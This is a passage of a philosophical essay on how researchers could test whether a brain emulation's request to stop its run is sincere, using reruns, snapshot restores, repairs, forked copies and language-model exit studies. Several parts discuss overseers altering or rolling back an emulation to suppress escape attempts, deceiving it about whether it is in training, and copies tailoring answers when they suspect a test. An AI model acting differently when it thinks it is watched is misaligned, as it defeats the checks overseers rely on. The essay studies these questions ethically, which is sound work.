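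Schank, in *Is Pseudoreplication a Pseudoproblem?*, disputes Hurlbert's diagnosis and argues that the concern comes from misunderstandings of hypothesis testing, statistical independence and other parts of statistics. But the limit on what reruns can establish doesn't depend on this dispute, because it also follows from a short calculation.

### Fluctuation, fault or wish

Suppose that after the emulation's first request the researchers assign probabilities to three explanations: 0.3 to a passing fluctuation, 0.3 to a shared fault and 0.4 to a settled wish. A fluctuation would lead to another request in 20 per cent of reruns with fresh noise, while a fault or a settled wish would do so in 95 per cent. This example uses invented numbers and treats the explanations as mutually exclusive, although a faulty emulation could also have a settled wish.

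After each rerun, the researchers multiply the probability of each explanation by how likely the outcome was under that explanation, then divide by the total so that the new probabilities add up to 1. If the first rerun ends in a request, the three products are 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285 and 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38. Dividing each by their total, 0.725, gives the second row of the table.

| Recurrences so far | Passing fluctuation | Shared fault | Settled wish |
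|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| 1 | 8.3% | 39.3% | 52.4% |
| 2 | 1.9% | 42.1% | 56.1% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 42.7% | 56.9% |
| 10 | under 0.00001% | 42.9% | 57.1% |

Three recurrences almost eliminate the fluctuation. The settled wish gains 17 percentage points, but the fault gains 13, and the ratio between them stays where it started. After n recurrences it is

P(fault) / P(wish) = (0.3 × 0.95ⁿ) / (0.4 × 0.95ⁿ) = 3/4,

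because the factor of 0.95ⁿ cancels. A thousand more reruns would leave the odds at 3 to 4, and the probability of a settled wish can never rise above 4/7, or about 57 per cent. This is the emulation's version of Dietrich and List's limit on juries.

The ratio would change if a fault and a wish had different recurrence rates. Suppose a fault led to a request 95 per cent of the time and a settled wish only 80 per cent, because an emulation that wants to stop may sometimes talk about something else. Each recurrence would then count slightly in favour of the fault, and after ten in a row the fault would be about four times as likely as the wish. An unbroken series of requests could therefore be evidence against a settled wish. A settled wish could also have the higher recurrence rate. To learn which rate is higher, researchers would need experience with many emulations whose faults they already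 knew about, and nobody has experience with any.

### When the request does not come back

If the first rerun ends without a request, the same numbers put the probability of the fluctuation at 87 per cent, the fault at 5 per cent and the settled wish at 7 per cent. This isn't enough to dismiss the original request as a fluke, because it assumes that an emulation with a settled wish voices it within the minute 95 per cent of the time. People often keep lasting wishes to themselves. Someone can want to leave a job for a year and mention it on only one evening. If the emulation voiced a settled wish in only half of its reruns, a silent rerun would leave the probability of the wish at 44 per cent and the fluctuation at 53 per cent.

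The original request might also have been a response to something the reruns leave out. Linssen and Koene imagine a blackmail virus that infects the computers hosting an emulation and tortures it unless somebody pays a ransom. If such an attack had begun half a minute before the request, reruns on a clean machine would probably produce a recurrence rate close to zero, even though the emulation had a very good reason to ask. Before the researchers count a rerun without a request as evidence against the original one, they need to know what the emulation was responding to and whether it happened again in the rerun.

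Sometimes the event that prompts the request may be a thought. Suppose that in the first run the emulation remembered that its daughter had died, and that in nine of ten reruns of the same minute the memory did not come to mind. Chance decided whether the emulation asked to stop, but the instance that asked was better informed. Its request should be judged by whether the memory is true and how much it matters to the emulation, and a low recurrence rate is not evidence about either.

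### Evidence that could separate a fault from a wish

In the calculation, reruns can't separate the fault from the wish because both lead to the same request equally often. The researchers need evidence that would differ between the two cases, and they could start by checking whether the emulation's reasons are true. Getting the same reason from every instance wouldn't help, since a stable fault can produce stable reasons. The woman with the electrode gave reasons too, but nobody could check her general statements about worthlessness and disgust with life. If the emulation says it wants to stop because it can no longer recognise its wife, the researchers can show it photographs. If its reason is a mistake, such as the belief that it has a train to catch, a fault becomes more likely.

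In *Voluntary and well-considered request*, the Dutch Regional Euthanasia Review Committees require anyone who asks for euthanasia to have decisional capacity. If an emulation lacked this capacity, the researchers would have grounds to doubt its request. Even an emulation that had it could be faulty, because a defect that only lowered its mood might leave its understanding intact.

The researchers could also compare the request with what they know of the volunteer's values from letters, diaries or interviews recorded before the scan. Linssen and Koene point out that tests of an emulation should measure how well it corresponds to the original, so a person with dyslexia should have an emulation with dyslexia. By the same reasoning, the emulation of someone with recurrent depression should be prone to depression, and its despair would be weaker evidence of a fault than despair in the emulation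 of someone who had never been depressed. A despairing request could therefore come from a faithful copy, and the researchers would still have to judge whether the emulation has the capacity to make that decision, as doctors already do with patients.

A mismatch between the request and the volunteer's values is also hard to interpret. Linssen and Koene expect personality, needs, desires and goals to change when somebody leaves their biological body, and they suggest giving the first tests immediately after the upload, before these changes build up. A lifelong opponent of suicide might reasonably decline to live in a computer. The best evidence would be a statement the volunteer made before the scan about when they would want a run to end. Researchers could compare it with the emulation's circumstances.

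The most direct evidence would come from testing the emulation's fidelity, which Linssen and Koene define as how closely the emulation corresponds to the original person. Unlike even a thousand reruns, such tests could help distinguish a fault from a wish. Linssen and Koene propose comparing patterns of neural firing, scores on standard tests of memory, planning and language, and the recall of personal memories. Suppose an emulation without a fault would pass this set of tests 90 per cent of the time and one with a fault 30 per cent. A pass would change the odds of fault to wish from 3:4 to (3 × 0.3):(4 × 0.9), or 1:4. If we ignore the tiny chance of a fluctuation, the wish would then have a probability of 80 per cent. After a failure, the fault would have a probability of 84 per cent.

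These pass rates are invented too, and 30 per cent may be optimistic for the faults that matter most here. A defect in the circuits that regulate mood could leave an emulation's memory and planning untouched. Testing more reruns would not help, because the same tests would miss the defect each time. Linssen and Koene themselves call even a comprehensive set of tests "necessary, but not sufficient". Koene adds in *From Structure to Self* (2025) that the standards for a successful emulation depend on assumptions about the philosophy of mind. Good scores will not satisfy somebody who doubts that behaviour is good evidence of feeling. Koene also raises the ethics of discarding imperfect emulations, which matters when an emulation fails the tests. Failing would make a fault more likely, but it would not make the emulation's distress any less likely to be real.

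Another approach is to change what the reruns share. Hurlbert's remedy for the lake is to spread the bags over several spots at each depth. Linssen and Koene suggest running alternative versions of an emulation with different time steps and numerical precision, which could expose faults in the simulation method. A second team could also rebuild the wiring from the original images to expose faults in the reconstruction, if someone had kept the zettabytes of data. The new version would start from the scan and might reach minute 40 in a different state. If it made no request, that would be hard to interpret, but a request from it would be much stronger evidence than one from another rerun of the old snapshot. Nobody could scan the destroyed brain again, so every version would share any fault in the scan.

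### Why recurrence still matters

Recurrence is still valuable because it all but rules out the worst mistake, permanently ending a run over a fluctuation. In the calculation, three reruns cut the probability that the request is a fluctuation from 30 per cent to 0.4 per cent. Belgium's euthanasia law, quoted by the Belgian Constitutional Court (2015), requires a request to be "voluntary, well-considered and repeated", so a repeated request must still be voluntary and well-considered. Hurlbert also recommends taking several samples from each experimental unit, because they make the measurement of that unit more precise. He objects only to counting them as evidence about other units.

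Repeating a measurement from the same state would be useful for moods too. In *The Quantitative Measurement of Reversible Acute Depression after Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation*, Simmons and Dashtipour (2015) gave a man with Parkinson's disease the same short depression questionnaire before, during and after a stimulator setting that made him acutely depressed. He scored 15, 19 and 6, with higher scores meaning deeper depression. The scores before and after differed by 9 points, so it is hard to tell whether the 15 was typical of him. Researchers with a snapshot could repeat the first measurement as often as they liked.

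Recurrence also makes a fault easier to find. The woman's doctors could trace her depression to one electrode contact because it returned whenever they used that contact and never when they used the others or only pretended to switch on the current. Engineers would have nothing to investigate if a request came once and never again, but if it appears in nearly every rerun, they can examine the same minute repeatedly and, if they find a defect, repair it and ask again.

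The strongest argument for counting recurrences is that the researchers may be able to act without knowing whether the request comes from a settled wish or a fault. After three recurrences, there is a 99.6 per cent probability that something lasting in the emulation leads it to ask to stop. Carrying on would override the wish if it is settled, and may leave the emulation in a despair that its builders caused if the request comes from a fault. Either is a good reason for the researchers to pause the run while they look for the cause, and they can resume it later.

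## What does restoring an earlier snapshot add?

In the invented case, the emulation at minute 40 was one minute from asking to stop. It already had the mood, beliefs and confusion of the previous forty minutes, and it may have been looking for the words. Restoring minute 40 therefore shows researchers little more than whether it voices a decision that was already forming. Restoring minute 0 tests the whole path to the decision, because everything that led to it has to happen again. By comparing the two, researchers can find out when the request became likely and perhaps what made it so. But anyone who can choose the starting point can also choose one from which the emulation won't ask to stop.

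### What each starting point tests

Let p₄₀ be the probability that the emulation asks to stop by minute 45 when researchers restart it from minute 40 with fresh noise, and let p₀ be the same probability from minute 0. A run from minute 0 could reach many different states by minute 40, and the saved state is only one of them. If we ignore runs that ask before minute 40, p₀ is an average over all these states:

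p₀ = Σ P(state x at minute 40 | snapshot at minute 0) × P(request by minute 45 | state x at minute 40).

Suppose that in one out of five runs from minute 0 the emulation comes to believe that its friends have abandoned it. It asks to stop 90 per cent of the time if it has this belief and 5 per cent of the time if it doesn't. Then p₀ = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22. If the belief had formed by minute 40 of the first run, p₄₀ is 0.9. Both figures are correct, because the emulation was very likely to ask by minute 40 of that run, but in most runs from minute 0 the belief would not have formed. As with the memory of the dead daughter, the low p₀ is no reason to think the request insincere.

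Going back further makes the inputs harder to control. For a minute or so, researchers can play the emulation the same sounds as in the first run. Over 41 minutes, fresh noise will lead it to say different things, and recorded replies would soon no longer fit the conversation. A researcher has to respond live, so the inputs change along with the noise. The researchers could follow a script to limit this variation, but p₀ would still depend partly on the script.

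Early snapshots also take longer to test. Twenty reruns to minute 45 take 100 minutes of the emulation's time if they start at minute 40, and 15 hours if they start at minute 0. Even the minute 0 snapshot is not a clean start, because it contains whatever the volunteer brought to the scan and any shared fault.

### When did the request begin?

With more snapshots, researchers could find when the request became likely to recur. In *The Age of Em*, a book that forecasts a society of working emulations, Robin Hanson (2016) estimates that emulations could afford to archive a copy at least every five minutes of their own time. At that rate the run would have left nine snapshots by minute 40, taking up roughly 12 to 23 petabytes. The invented case has only three, but the researchers can make the missing ones. They start an exact replay from minute 20, save its state at minute 30, and measure the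 recurrence rate from there. If the rate is still low, the change came later, and they do the same at minute 35. Five such halvings would narrow a 20-minute gap to less than 40 seconds.

The method works best when the rate jumps. The invented rates below show a jump and a gradual rise, both ending at 90 per cent:

| Snapshot restored | Rate if an event prompted the request | Rate if something drifted |
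|---|---|---|
| Minute 0 | 10% | 10% |
| Minute 10 | 10% | 30% |
| Minute 20 | 12% | 50% |
| Minute 30 | 85% | 70% |
| Minute 40 | 90% | 90% |

In the middle column, something happened between minutes 20 and 30. The log might show that a researcher mentioned the death of a friend at minute 27, or that a processor failed. Ten or twenty reruns from each snapshot would be enough to detect a jump that large. Gradual drift is harder to detect. With 20 reruns, a rate of 50 per cent has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so the step from 50 to 70 per cent could easily be chance.

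An error in the model can cause drift. If the software released a simulated chemical slightly faster than it removed it, the level would slowly rise in every run, whatever the conversation was about. Engineers could look for variables that keep moving in one direction and compare their values with the range in living tissue. A sound emulation may also drift, since people get tired and bored. Hanson expects even good emulations to become inflexible with experience, but only over centuries of their own time, so a steep change within 41 minutes would need another explanation.

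Knowing when the request became likely can also help the researchers judge whether the emulation's confusion caused it. If the request became likely at minute 10 and the emulation first muddled names at minute 25, the confusion can't have caused the request, unless it was present earlier and nobody noticed. If the confusion came first, it may have caused the request.

If reruns from minute 0 often lead to a request to stop, the request was predictable at minute 0, but the emulation might not have wanted to stop yet. Similarly, someone who is about to hear that her son has died will predictably grieve, though she isn't grieving now. To learn what the emulation wants at minute 0, researchers have to restore that state and ask it then.

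### Repairing the model and running it again

If the researchers find a suspicious parameter, they can correct it, restore a snapshot and see whether the request disappears. The result may depend on which snapshot they restore. If the faulty parameter has been distorting the emulation's chemistry for forty minutes, the snapshot from minute 40 contains the distorted chemistry, and the emulation may still ask to stop after the repair. Making the repair at minute 0 prevents the distortion from building up. But if the scan itself was wrong, the error is already in the state at minute 0, and the researchers would have to correct that state as well as the rule that updates it.

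If the repair works and the emulation no longer asks to stop, one reading is that the engineers have cured a symptom. When doctors switched off the current in the woman's electrode, her wish to die went away, and nobody thinks they replaced her with a different person. This reading is strongest if the engineers had a reason unrelated to the request for calling the old value wrong, such as a measurement from living tissue. It also gains support if the repair improves things they weren't aiming at, for example if the emulation now gets the year right and knows who the researcher is.

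On the other reading, the engineers changed the person until she stopped complaining. The request's disappearance shows that the parameter helped cause it, but a healthy brain's parameters help cause every request it makes. Engineers could probably remove a widow's grief by turning down the circuits that produce it, but that wouldn't show that her grief was a defect.

The repaired emulation's own approval won't settle the matter. Bradley and Saad's *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes Emma, an emulation that a fictional company, OpenMind, builds from scans of thousands of volunteers and then alters until her goals suit human purposes. When overseers notice a troublesome pattern in her thinking or behaviour, an automated process changes her neural parameters to remove it and leaves the useful parts of her mind alone. The process also makes her hold her values deeply and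 experience them as authentic. If asked, she would presumably say she was glad of the changes.

The researchers could borrow a control from the electrode case, in which the doctors sometimes only pretended to change the current. They could restore the same snapshot each time and alter other parameters by similar amounts. If most of these changes also stopped the request, the repair's success would be little evidence that the fault had caused it. Putting the fault back should also bring the request back.

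The number of repairs the testers try matters a great deal. In the made-up example, repeated requests alone left the odds of a shared fault against a settled wish at 3 to 4.

  

Suppose that correcting a faulty parameter ends the requests 80 per cent of the time, and that an equally large change to a sound model ends requests that come from a settled wish 20 per cent of the time, by disturbing the brain. If the engineers suspect one parameter and correcting it ends the requests, the odds of a fault become (3 × 0.8):(4 × 0.2), or 3:1, and its probability rises from 43 to 75 per cent. Suppose instead that they try ten parameters, including the faulty one if there is one, and report only the change that worked. At least one change would succeed 97 per cent of the time if there was a fault and 89 per cent of the time if the wish was settled, so the probability of a fault would rise only from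 43 to 45 per cent.

### Restoring until the answer changes

An operator who wants the emulation to carry on doesn't need to change any parameters. If the emulation asks to stop in 95 per cent of reruns, it makes no request in one out of 20 on average, and the operator can keep restoring the snapshot from minute 40 until one of those runs comes up. Nobody else would know about the earlier runs unless someone kept their logs.

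That instance might still ask a few minutes later, but frequent snapshots make this easy to get around. Suppose the emulation has an even chance of asking to stop in any given minute. The chance that it goes an hour without asking is one in 2⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion. But an operator who saves the state after each minute without a request, and goes back one minute whenever it asks, needs an average of two attempts per minute. After about 120 attempts, which take at most two hours of the emulation's time, the operator has an unbroken hour in which it never asked to stop, and every minute of that record is genuine output of the model.

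Conversely, an heir who wanted the emulation gone could keep restoring it until a passing low mood produced a request to stop. If that happened in 2 per cent of reruns, it would take 50 attempts on average.

In Emma's story, OpenMind restores her mainly for safety and productivity rather than to silence her. Her designers worry that a misaligned emulation could endanger humanity, so they respond to her undesirable choices by erasing her memory, adjusting her parameters and running more tests. They erase her memory regularly even when she behaves well, in case she is forming subversive plans. They also roll her back to earlier, more productive states, and find that for many office tasks she works best if she believes she has just woken from a nap after a pleasant holiday. When they first ask her, Emma says she would prefer to leave the research centre. Her escape attempts later become rare,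 but by then no one can tell whether she has come to like the place or her designers have removed her dislike of it. Bradley and Saad don't present Emma's treatment as typical of what emulations will face. Under the same routine, though, a stop request would count as an undesirable choice and be deleted.

The commercial motive is just as strong. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, proposes saving emulations regularly, finding the most productive state and copying it for each short task, then deleting the copy. He thinks this might multiply output severalfold for jobs that take less than an hour. Hanson expects most emulations to be temporary copies of this sort. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), which loosely paraphrases Hanson's more abstract account, gives the example of an employer who lets an emulated surgeon sleep for one night, saves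 the rested state and restores it whenever the surgeon tires. The employer could also give the surgeon a single holiday and reuse the state saved after it.

Such an employer may never hear a request to stop, let alone suppress one. Choosing a snapshot because the emulation works hard and cheerfully also selects, unintentionally, for one that doesn't want to stop. Hanson thinks that emulations would usually have a right to suicide, but the right would do little for a surgeon who is always restored to the morning before he might have used it. So when someone has picked the moment at which an emulation wakes up, its contentment is weak evidence of how it feels about its life.

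By contrast, Hanson also suggests that archived copies could clarify what an emulation knew and intended when there is a legal dispute. A court could restore the state at minute 40 to see whether the emulation meant what it said, but the court would need to know that it had been given every relevant snapshot.

### Rules fixed before the first restore

Medical research has a milder version of this problem, because a company can run twenty trials of a useless drug and publish the one that seems to work. The usual remedy is to register each trial and its main measure of success in advance. Before restoring anything, researchers who test a stop request could likewise write down the time window, the definition of a request, which snapshots they will use, how many reruns they will make from each and what they will do at each recurrence rate. They would then base the decision on all the runs, so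 that one run without a request could not cancel the requests in nineteen others.

The plan also needs a limit on the total number of reruns. Otherwise an operator who disliked the result could keep registering new tests. Any repair should count as a new test, with its own reason recorded beforehand.

The instance that asked to stop needs protection too. *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment* (2015), a fictional guide for people who run a copyable mind called LoadBear, treats a rollback as much like killing the active copy, and LoadBear's charter forbids rollbacks without his prior consent. A strict rule like this would let a confused emulation block a test that might reveal its confusion. Researchers could avoid most of this difficulty by pausing the instance that asked and running the tests on copies of earlier snapshots. Its request would then stay open until they answered it,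 and no later run could overwrite it.

An outside body would have to hold the snapshots and the logs, because an operator who keeps a private copy could ignore a written plan. Bradley and Saad consider a welfare officer inside the company who would defend Emma's interests, but doubt that this would be enough. They also point out that the company has an incentive to prevent the appearance of suffering, whether or not it prevents the suffering itself. An operator who controls restores could very easily make it look as if Emma isn't suffering.

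As another safeguard, Hanson suggests in Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs* that copies could agree to the terms of their lives before anyone creates them. An emulation might accept in advance that researchers will test any request to stop with twenty reruns and honour it if most of the reruns repeat it. But an operator could restore an emulation to an earlier state and ask again until it accepted bad terms. The volunteer should therefore settle the terms before the scan, when nobody can do this to them.

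### When the earlier state wants to go on

Suppose the researchers follow the rules, restore minute 0 and ask the emulation whether it wants to stop. It says no, clearly and without muddling any names, although it said yes at minute 41. Philosophers have debated a similar conflict in people with dementia. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seems remarkably happy, and supposes that while competent she signed a document refusing treatment for any other serious illness. He distinguishes experiential interests, such as comfort and pleasure, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. He thinks Margo can no longer form a view about her critical interests, so her earlier decision should prevail even though she now enjoys her life.

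Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that many people take life one day at a time rather than planning it as a whole. People who sign advance directives also know little about what dementia will be like for them, and they can't revise their choice once they find out. She would give priority to the patient's current interests.

Dworkin's argument gives authority to the emulation's clear answer at minute 0 only if the emulation has lost decisional capacity by minute 41. If it still has capacity, the later answer is a competent person changing her mind. Dresser's argument would focus on the distress at minute 41 whether or not the emulation has capacity. But her argument relies on the fact that only one Margo is still there to be helped or harmed. An emulation restored to minute 0 is as present as the one that asked to stop, and it has interests of its own.

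Because the earlier and later instances can both exist, the researchers may not have to choose between them. They could end the run that asked to stop and let another continue from minute 0. Hanson expects emulations to see the ending of a short-lived copy as only a part of oneself that one chooses not to remember, and someone who shares that attitude might be satisfied with this. The later instance might not be, if it wanted nobody to go through those 41 minutes again. If the recurrence rate from minute 0 is 22 per cent, the continued run would probably never come to want what the later instance wanted. If the rate is 95 per cent, the researchers would be granting the earlier instance's wish knowing that it will almost certainly come to want what the later one did.

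They could tell the instance at minute 0 about the request and ask again. The philosopher L. A. Paul gives a reason to doubt that this would be enough. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she argues that some experiences, such as having a first child, teach people something they could not have learned otherwise and also change what they care about. Beforehand, people can't know what the experience will be like for them or assume they will judge it by their present preferences. If the emulation learned between minutes 0 and 41 what it is like to be an emulation, its earlier self may be badly placed to decide for its later self.

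Some of Paul's critics reply that people can learn a good deal from those who have already had the experience. Paul answers that other people's reports may not apply to you. An emulation has a much better witness, one that was identical to it 41 minutes earlier, so this part of Paul's problem is smaller. But the witness can't resolve the change in what the emulation cares about, because its report reflects the changed preferences.

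The researchers should therefore give a lot of weight to what happened between the two snapshots. If the emulation learned something true, such as that its wife had died before the scan was finished, the later answer is better informed and the refusal at minute 0 is out of date. If a chemical level drifted out of the human range, the earlier answer is the better guide to what the volunteer would want, though the later instance is still suffering and the researchers still have to respond. The hardest case is when nothing in the log or the model explains the change. Bradley and Saad observe that Emma's consent at one point would not guarantee her consent at others, and the same is true of a wish to continue. Without a reason to distrust the later state, the researchers can't use the earlier answer to overrule the later one.

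## What can copies asked under different conditions reveal?

Researchers can restore different snapshots to find out when the emulation's request became likely. To find out what the request depends on, they can fork one snapshot and treat the instances differently. The instances start out identical, and afterwards they differ only in their random numbers and in what the researchers do to them. Clinical trials need large groups because patients differ from one another before treatment.

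### Choosing what to change

In the invented case, the researchers could vary the conditions that made them doubt the request. The emulation mistook the researcher for a former colleague, and people tell colleagues things they wouldn't tell a stranger, so somebody with a different face and voice could ask some of the copies the question. Changing the surroundings takes more care, because it would be alarming if a simulated hospital ward suddenly turned into a garden. The researcher would have to suggest a walk there instead.

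What the emulation knows may be the most important condition to vary. It never mentioned the three snapshots, so it may not know that the researchers can pause its run and resume it later. They could explain this to half of the instances. If those instances then asked for a pause, "stop" probably meant that the emulation wanted a rest. If they asked the researchers to stop the run and also delete the snapshots, they had understood the explanation and wanted the end to be final. Unlike simply rerunning the minute, this would provide evidence about understanding and appreciation, two of the abilities that make up decisional capacity.

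All the instances should start from minute 40, before the request. Using the same random numbers in every condition would help isolate the treatment's effect for less than a second, because a different word from the researcher would disturb the emulation's activity far more than the single extra spike did in Izhikevich and Edelman's simulation. The researchers would therefore need to run many instances in each condition and compare the averages.

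### Two wordings, with and without relief

Suppose the log shows that the emulation had complained of a headache since minute 30, and that the researcher had said, "You sound as if you've had enough," just before the request. Either could have prompted it. The researchers start 80 instances from minute 40. Half of them hear the leading remark, and the other half hear a neutral question, "Would you like to carry on, or would you like to stop?" In each half, 20 instances get no relief and 20 get a simulated painkiller that reduces activity in the model's pain pathways. The table shows five invented results, as the percentage of instances in each condition that ask to stop by minute 45.

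| Leading, no relief | Neutral, no relief | Leading, relief | Neutral, relief | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 90% | 85% | Neither the headache nor the wording matters much |
| 90% | 85% | 15% | 10% | Pain, or something else that the relief changes |
| 90% | 10% | 85% | 10% | Suggestion |
| 90% | 15% | 15% | 10% | Suggestion that works only on an emulation in pain |
| 90% | 85% | 85% | 10% | Pain or a leading remark is enough by itself |

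The condition with the leading remark and no pain relief is closest to the first run, so its rate of requests to stop is 90 per cent in every row. In the second row, the request nearly vanishes with relief, which points to a cause the researchers can treat. They should treat the headache of the instance that made the request, ask it again whether it wants to stop, and check that the drug relieved the pain without making the emulation too drowsy to ask for anything. If the relieved instances chat about their plans and say they would like to carry on, the headache was probably the reason for the request. If they mumble and fall silent, the drug has only sedated them. If the headache comes back whenever the drug wears off, or the drug stops working, the request to stop is a reasonable response to untreatable pain.

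In the third row the request depends on the researcher's remark. The emulation may have agreed out of politeness, or because in its confusion it took the remark as a fact about itself. The researchers could check whether it agrees with any suggestion by asking the opposite, "You're happy to carry on, aren't you?" If it agreed with that too, its answers to leading questions wouldn't show what it wants. The neutral question isn't perfectly neutral, since it offers one option before the other, so half of the instances should hear the options in the reverse order.

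The fourth row would be easy to misread because it took both pain and suggestion to produce the request. Someone who tested only the relief would conclude that pain caused it, while someone who tested only the wording would blame suggestion. A person with a bad headache may agree to almost anything that sounds like an end to it, so this emulation needs a painkiller and more careful questioning.

Results this clear are unlikely. With 20 instances in each condition, researchers estimate the overall effect of relief by comparing 40 instances with 40 others, which gives a standard error of at most about 11 percentage points. To find out whether relief changes the effect of the wording, they have to compare two differences, and the standard error can reach 22 points. Reducing it to 11 would require four times as many instances, and half of them would have a headache.

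The result in the first row needs the most further investigation. A settled wish would produce it, but so would a shared fault that lowers the emulation's mood in a way the painkiller doesn't affect, or a cause the researchers haven't thought of. For example, the emulation might be lonely, and a visit from its daughter might change more answers than any drug.

### Language models that can leave a conversation

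Nobody can run a forked test on a human emulation, but researchers have done something similar with language models. In *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025) gave models three ways to leave a conversation: calling a software tool, writing a set phrase, or answering a question, inserted after one of their replies, about whether they wanted to leave. The researchers then removed the question and answer before continuing the conversation, so they had put the question only to a fork. When models continued real conversations between people and chatbots, they left 0.28 to 32 per cent of them, depending on the model and the method. Many of these exits were doubtful, because another model had written the earlier replies, which seemed to make leaving more likely, and because about 22 per cent of one model's apparent wishes to leave were misunderstandings. For example, if a user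 had been asking it to rephrase things, it might treat the question as more text to rephrase. After allowing for both problems, the researchers estimated a range of 0.06 to 7 per cent.

Small changes in the question could have large effects. On 59 harmless prompts, one small model, which left unusually often, chose to leave 59 per cent of the time when the question mentioned leaving first and 11 per cent of the time when it mentioned continuing first. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, a report from a research sprint, Hung (2026) put the same 15 outcomes to eight models in five question formats. Among the five models with complete data, about 88 per cent of the variation that distinguished one model's preferences from another's changed with the format. Asking ten times instead of five in each format would have raised the reliability of a model's ranking only from 0.35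 to 0.38, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Doubling the number of formats would have raised it to 0.52. If emulations behaved similarly, a hundred reruns with one wording would be less informative than ten reruns with each of ten wordings.

Matched controls also matter when comparing copies. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) describes conversations in which a model tries to solve impossible puzzles and is told that every answer is wrong. Each conversation ends with the same neutral turn as a control conversation without the rejection, and the model fills in a mood questionnaire in a side branch. Because the endings match, a difference in mood scores must come from what happened earlier. Researchers could likewise ask every instance of an emulation the same final question.

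These studies offer useful methods but weak evidence about what an emulation would do. A language model learns from human writing, which includes many people who want to leave, and then from its developer's training in how an assistant should behave. Like a model trained on somebody's diary, it could produce the words of a request without the processes that would make them one. Ensign and colleagues also asked their models mainly about switching to a new conversation, which is very different from asking an emulation about ending its run. They point out that people's preferences also change with a question's wording, and they don't treat such changes as a reason to ignore a model's preferences. Researchers likewise shouldn't dismiss an emulation's request just because rewording the question lowers its recurrence rate from 80 to 65 per cent.

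### Telling the copies about the test

An emulated person who is asked whether she wants to leave would probably wonder why she is being asked, though a language model may not, and what she concludes could change her answer.

Suppose the researchers tell all 80 instances that the one that first asked to stop is paused, and that they will end its run if at least 40 of the 80 ask to stop. Each instance then has a reason to answer based on what it wants to happen to the paused instance rather than on how it feels. An instance whose headache was relieved may feel well and still ask to stop, because it remembers the headache and knows that the paused instance would wake up with it. Another may want to stop but say otherwise because it doesn't want to be responsible for ending someone else.

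Such tactics could affect many of the 80 answers at once, because the instances share their memories, temperament and ways of reasoning. A single answer would decide the outcome only about 9 per cent of the time if the other 79 were as likely to ask to stop as not. But an instance that talks itself into exaggerating can expect many of the others to do the same, so it may reason as though it were answering for all of them. In that case, 80 requests might come from a single piece of reasoning.

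Ensign and colleagues told their models that the answer would not affect the conversation, which removes the motive to choose an answer for its effect. At least one model didn't always understand this. It would call the leaving tool repeatedly, sometimes 5 to 15 times, before giving up and doing what the user had asked. An emulation would understand, but it would also know that nobody would act on its request. That could easily make somebody who wants to stop more desperate, and the test would then have changed what it was measuring.

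Alternatively, the researchers could say nothing and let each instance believe it was the only one. That is deception, which may wrong the instances whatever the result. In Bradley and Saad's example, OpenMind wants to know how Emma will behave after her release, so it makes her believe during training that she has already been released. After her release, it could keep her unsure whether she was still in training. Researchers testing a stop request have a similar incentive to deceive, because an emulation that suspects a test may tailor its answer to the test.

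It would also be hard to keep the testing secret from the emulation. If the volunteer settled the terms of testing before the scan, the emulation would remember doing so, and every instance would know that any conversation about stopping might be part of a test. The researchers could still hide from each instance which one it was.

### Not knowing which copy one is

The philosopher Adam Elga considers somebody in this position in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*. Dr. Evil is in a battlestation on the moon, about to destroy the Earth, when he receives a message from people he knows never lie. They have created a duplicate of him in a replica of the battlestation, with exactly the same experiences, including reading this message. They will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders. Dr. Evil doesn't care about the duplicate, but Elga argues that he should think himself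 equally likely to be either of them, and so has a selfish reason to surrender.

Elga's argument for equal probabilities uses a simpler case. While Al sleeps, researchers toss a coin that has a 10 per cent chance of landing heads, and they duplicate him whatever the result. On waking, Al has four possibilities to consider: heads or tails, and for each of them that he is Al or the duplicate. Elga claims that Al should give heads a probability of 10 per cent when he wakes, and still 10 per cent if he learns that he is Al. He should also keep to 10 per cent if he learns that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. The last two claims together give

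P(heads, Al) / [P(heads, Al) + P(tails, Al)] = P(heads, Al) / [P(heads, Al) + P(tails, duplicate)],

so "tails and I am Al" must be exactly as probable as "tails and I am the duplicate". Tails has a probability of 90 per cent in all, so each gets 45 per cent. For Al to give heads 10 per cent if he learns that he is Al, "heads and I am Al" must have 5 per cent, which leaves 5 per cent for "heads and I am the duplicate". Al should be evenly divided about who he is.

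The third claim is the controversial one. To defend it, Elga imagines that the researchers wake only Al if the coin lands heads and only the duplicate if it lands tails. Whoever wakes up remembers being Al. If he trusted that memory, he would conclude that the coin had landed heads however it had actually landed, even though heads had only a 10 per cent chance. Elga thinks that he has learned nothing about the coin by waking up. Weatherson (2005) rejects the principle in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?* He argues that such rules usually confuse risk with uncertainty (roughly, known odds with unknown odds), and that they lead to incoherence in some paradoxical cases.

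On Elga's principle, an emulation that knew the protocol would have to suspect that it was a copy. If the first run ended in a request and the researchers then made 80 reruns, 81 instances passed through the same state at minute 40. Each instance that assumes all this has happened should be about 99 per cent confident that it is a rerun. On Weatherson's view, it might not be justified in assigning a probability. But it can still wonder whether it is in a test, and that is enough to change its answer. The principle also applies only while the instances can't tell their situations apart. An instance whose headache lifts for no apparent reason could work out that it is in the relief group.

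The researchers could make this uncertainty much less harmful by promising that each instance's answer will decide what happens to that instance. An instance would then have a reason to say honestly whether it wants to stop or carry on, even if it doesn't know whether it is the first run or the fifty-third rerun. If the researchers also used the answers to decide about the paused instance, instances would again have some motive to answer in whatever way would influence that decision, but it would no longer be their only motive. The promise would be expensive because it commits the researchers to running every instance that wants to carry on.

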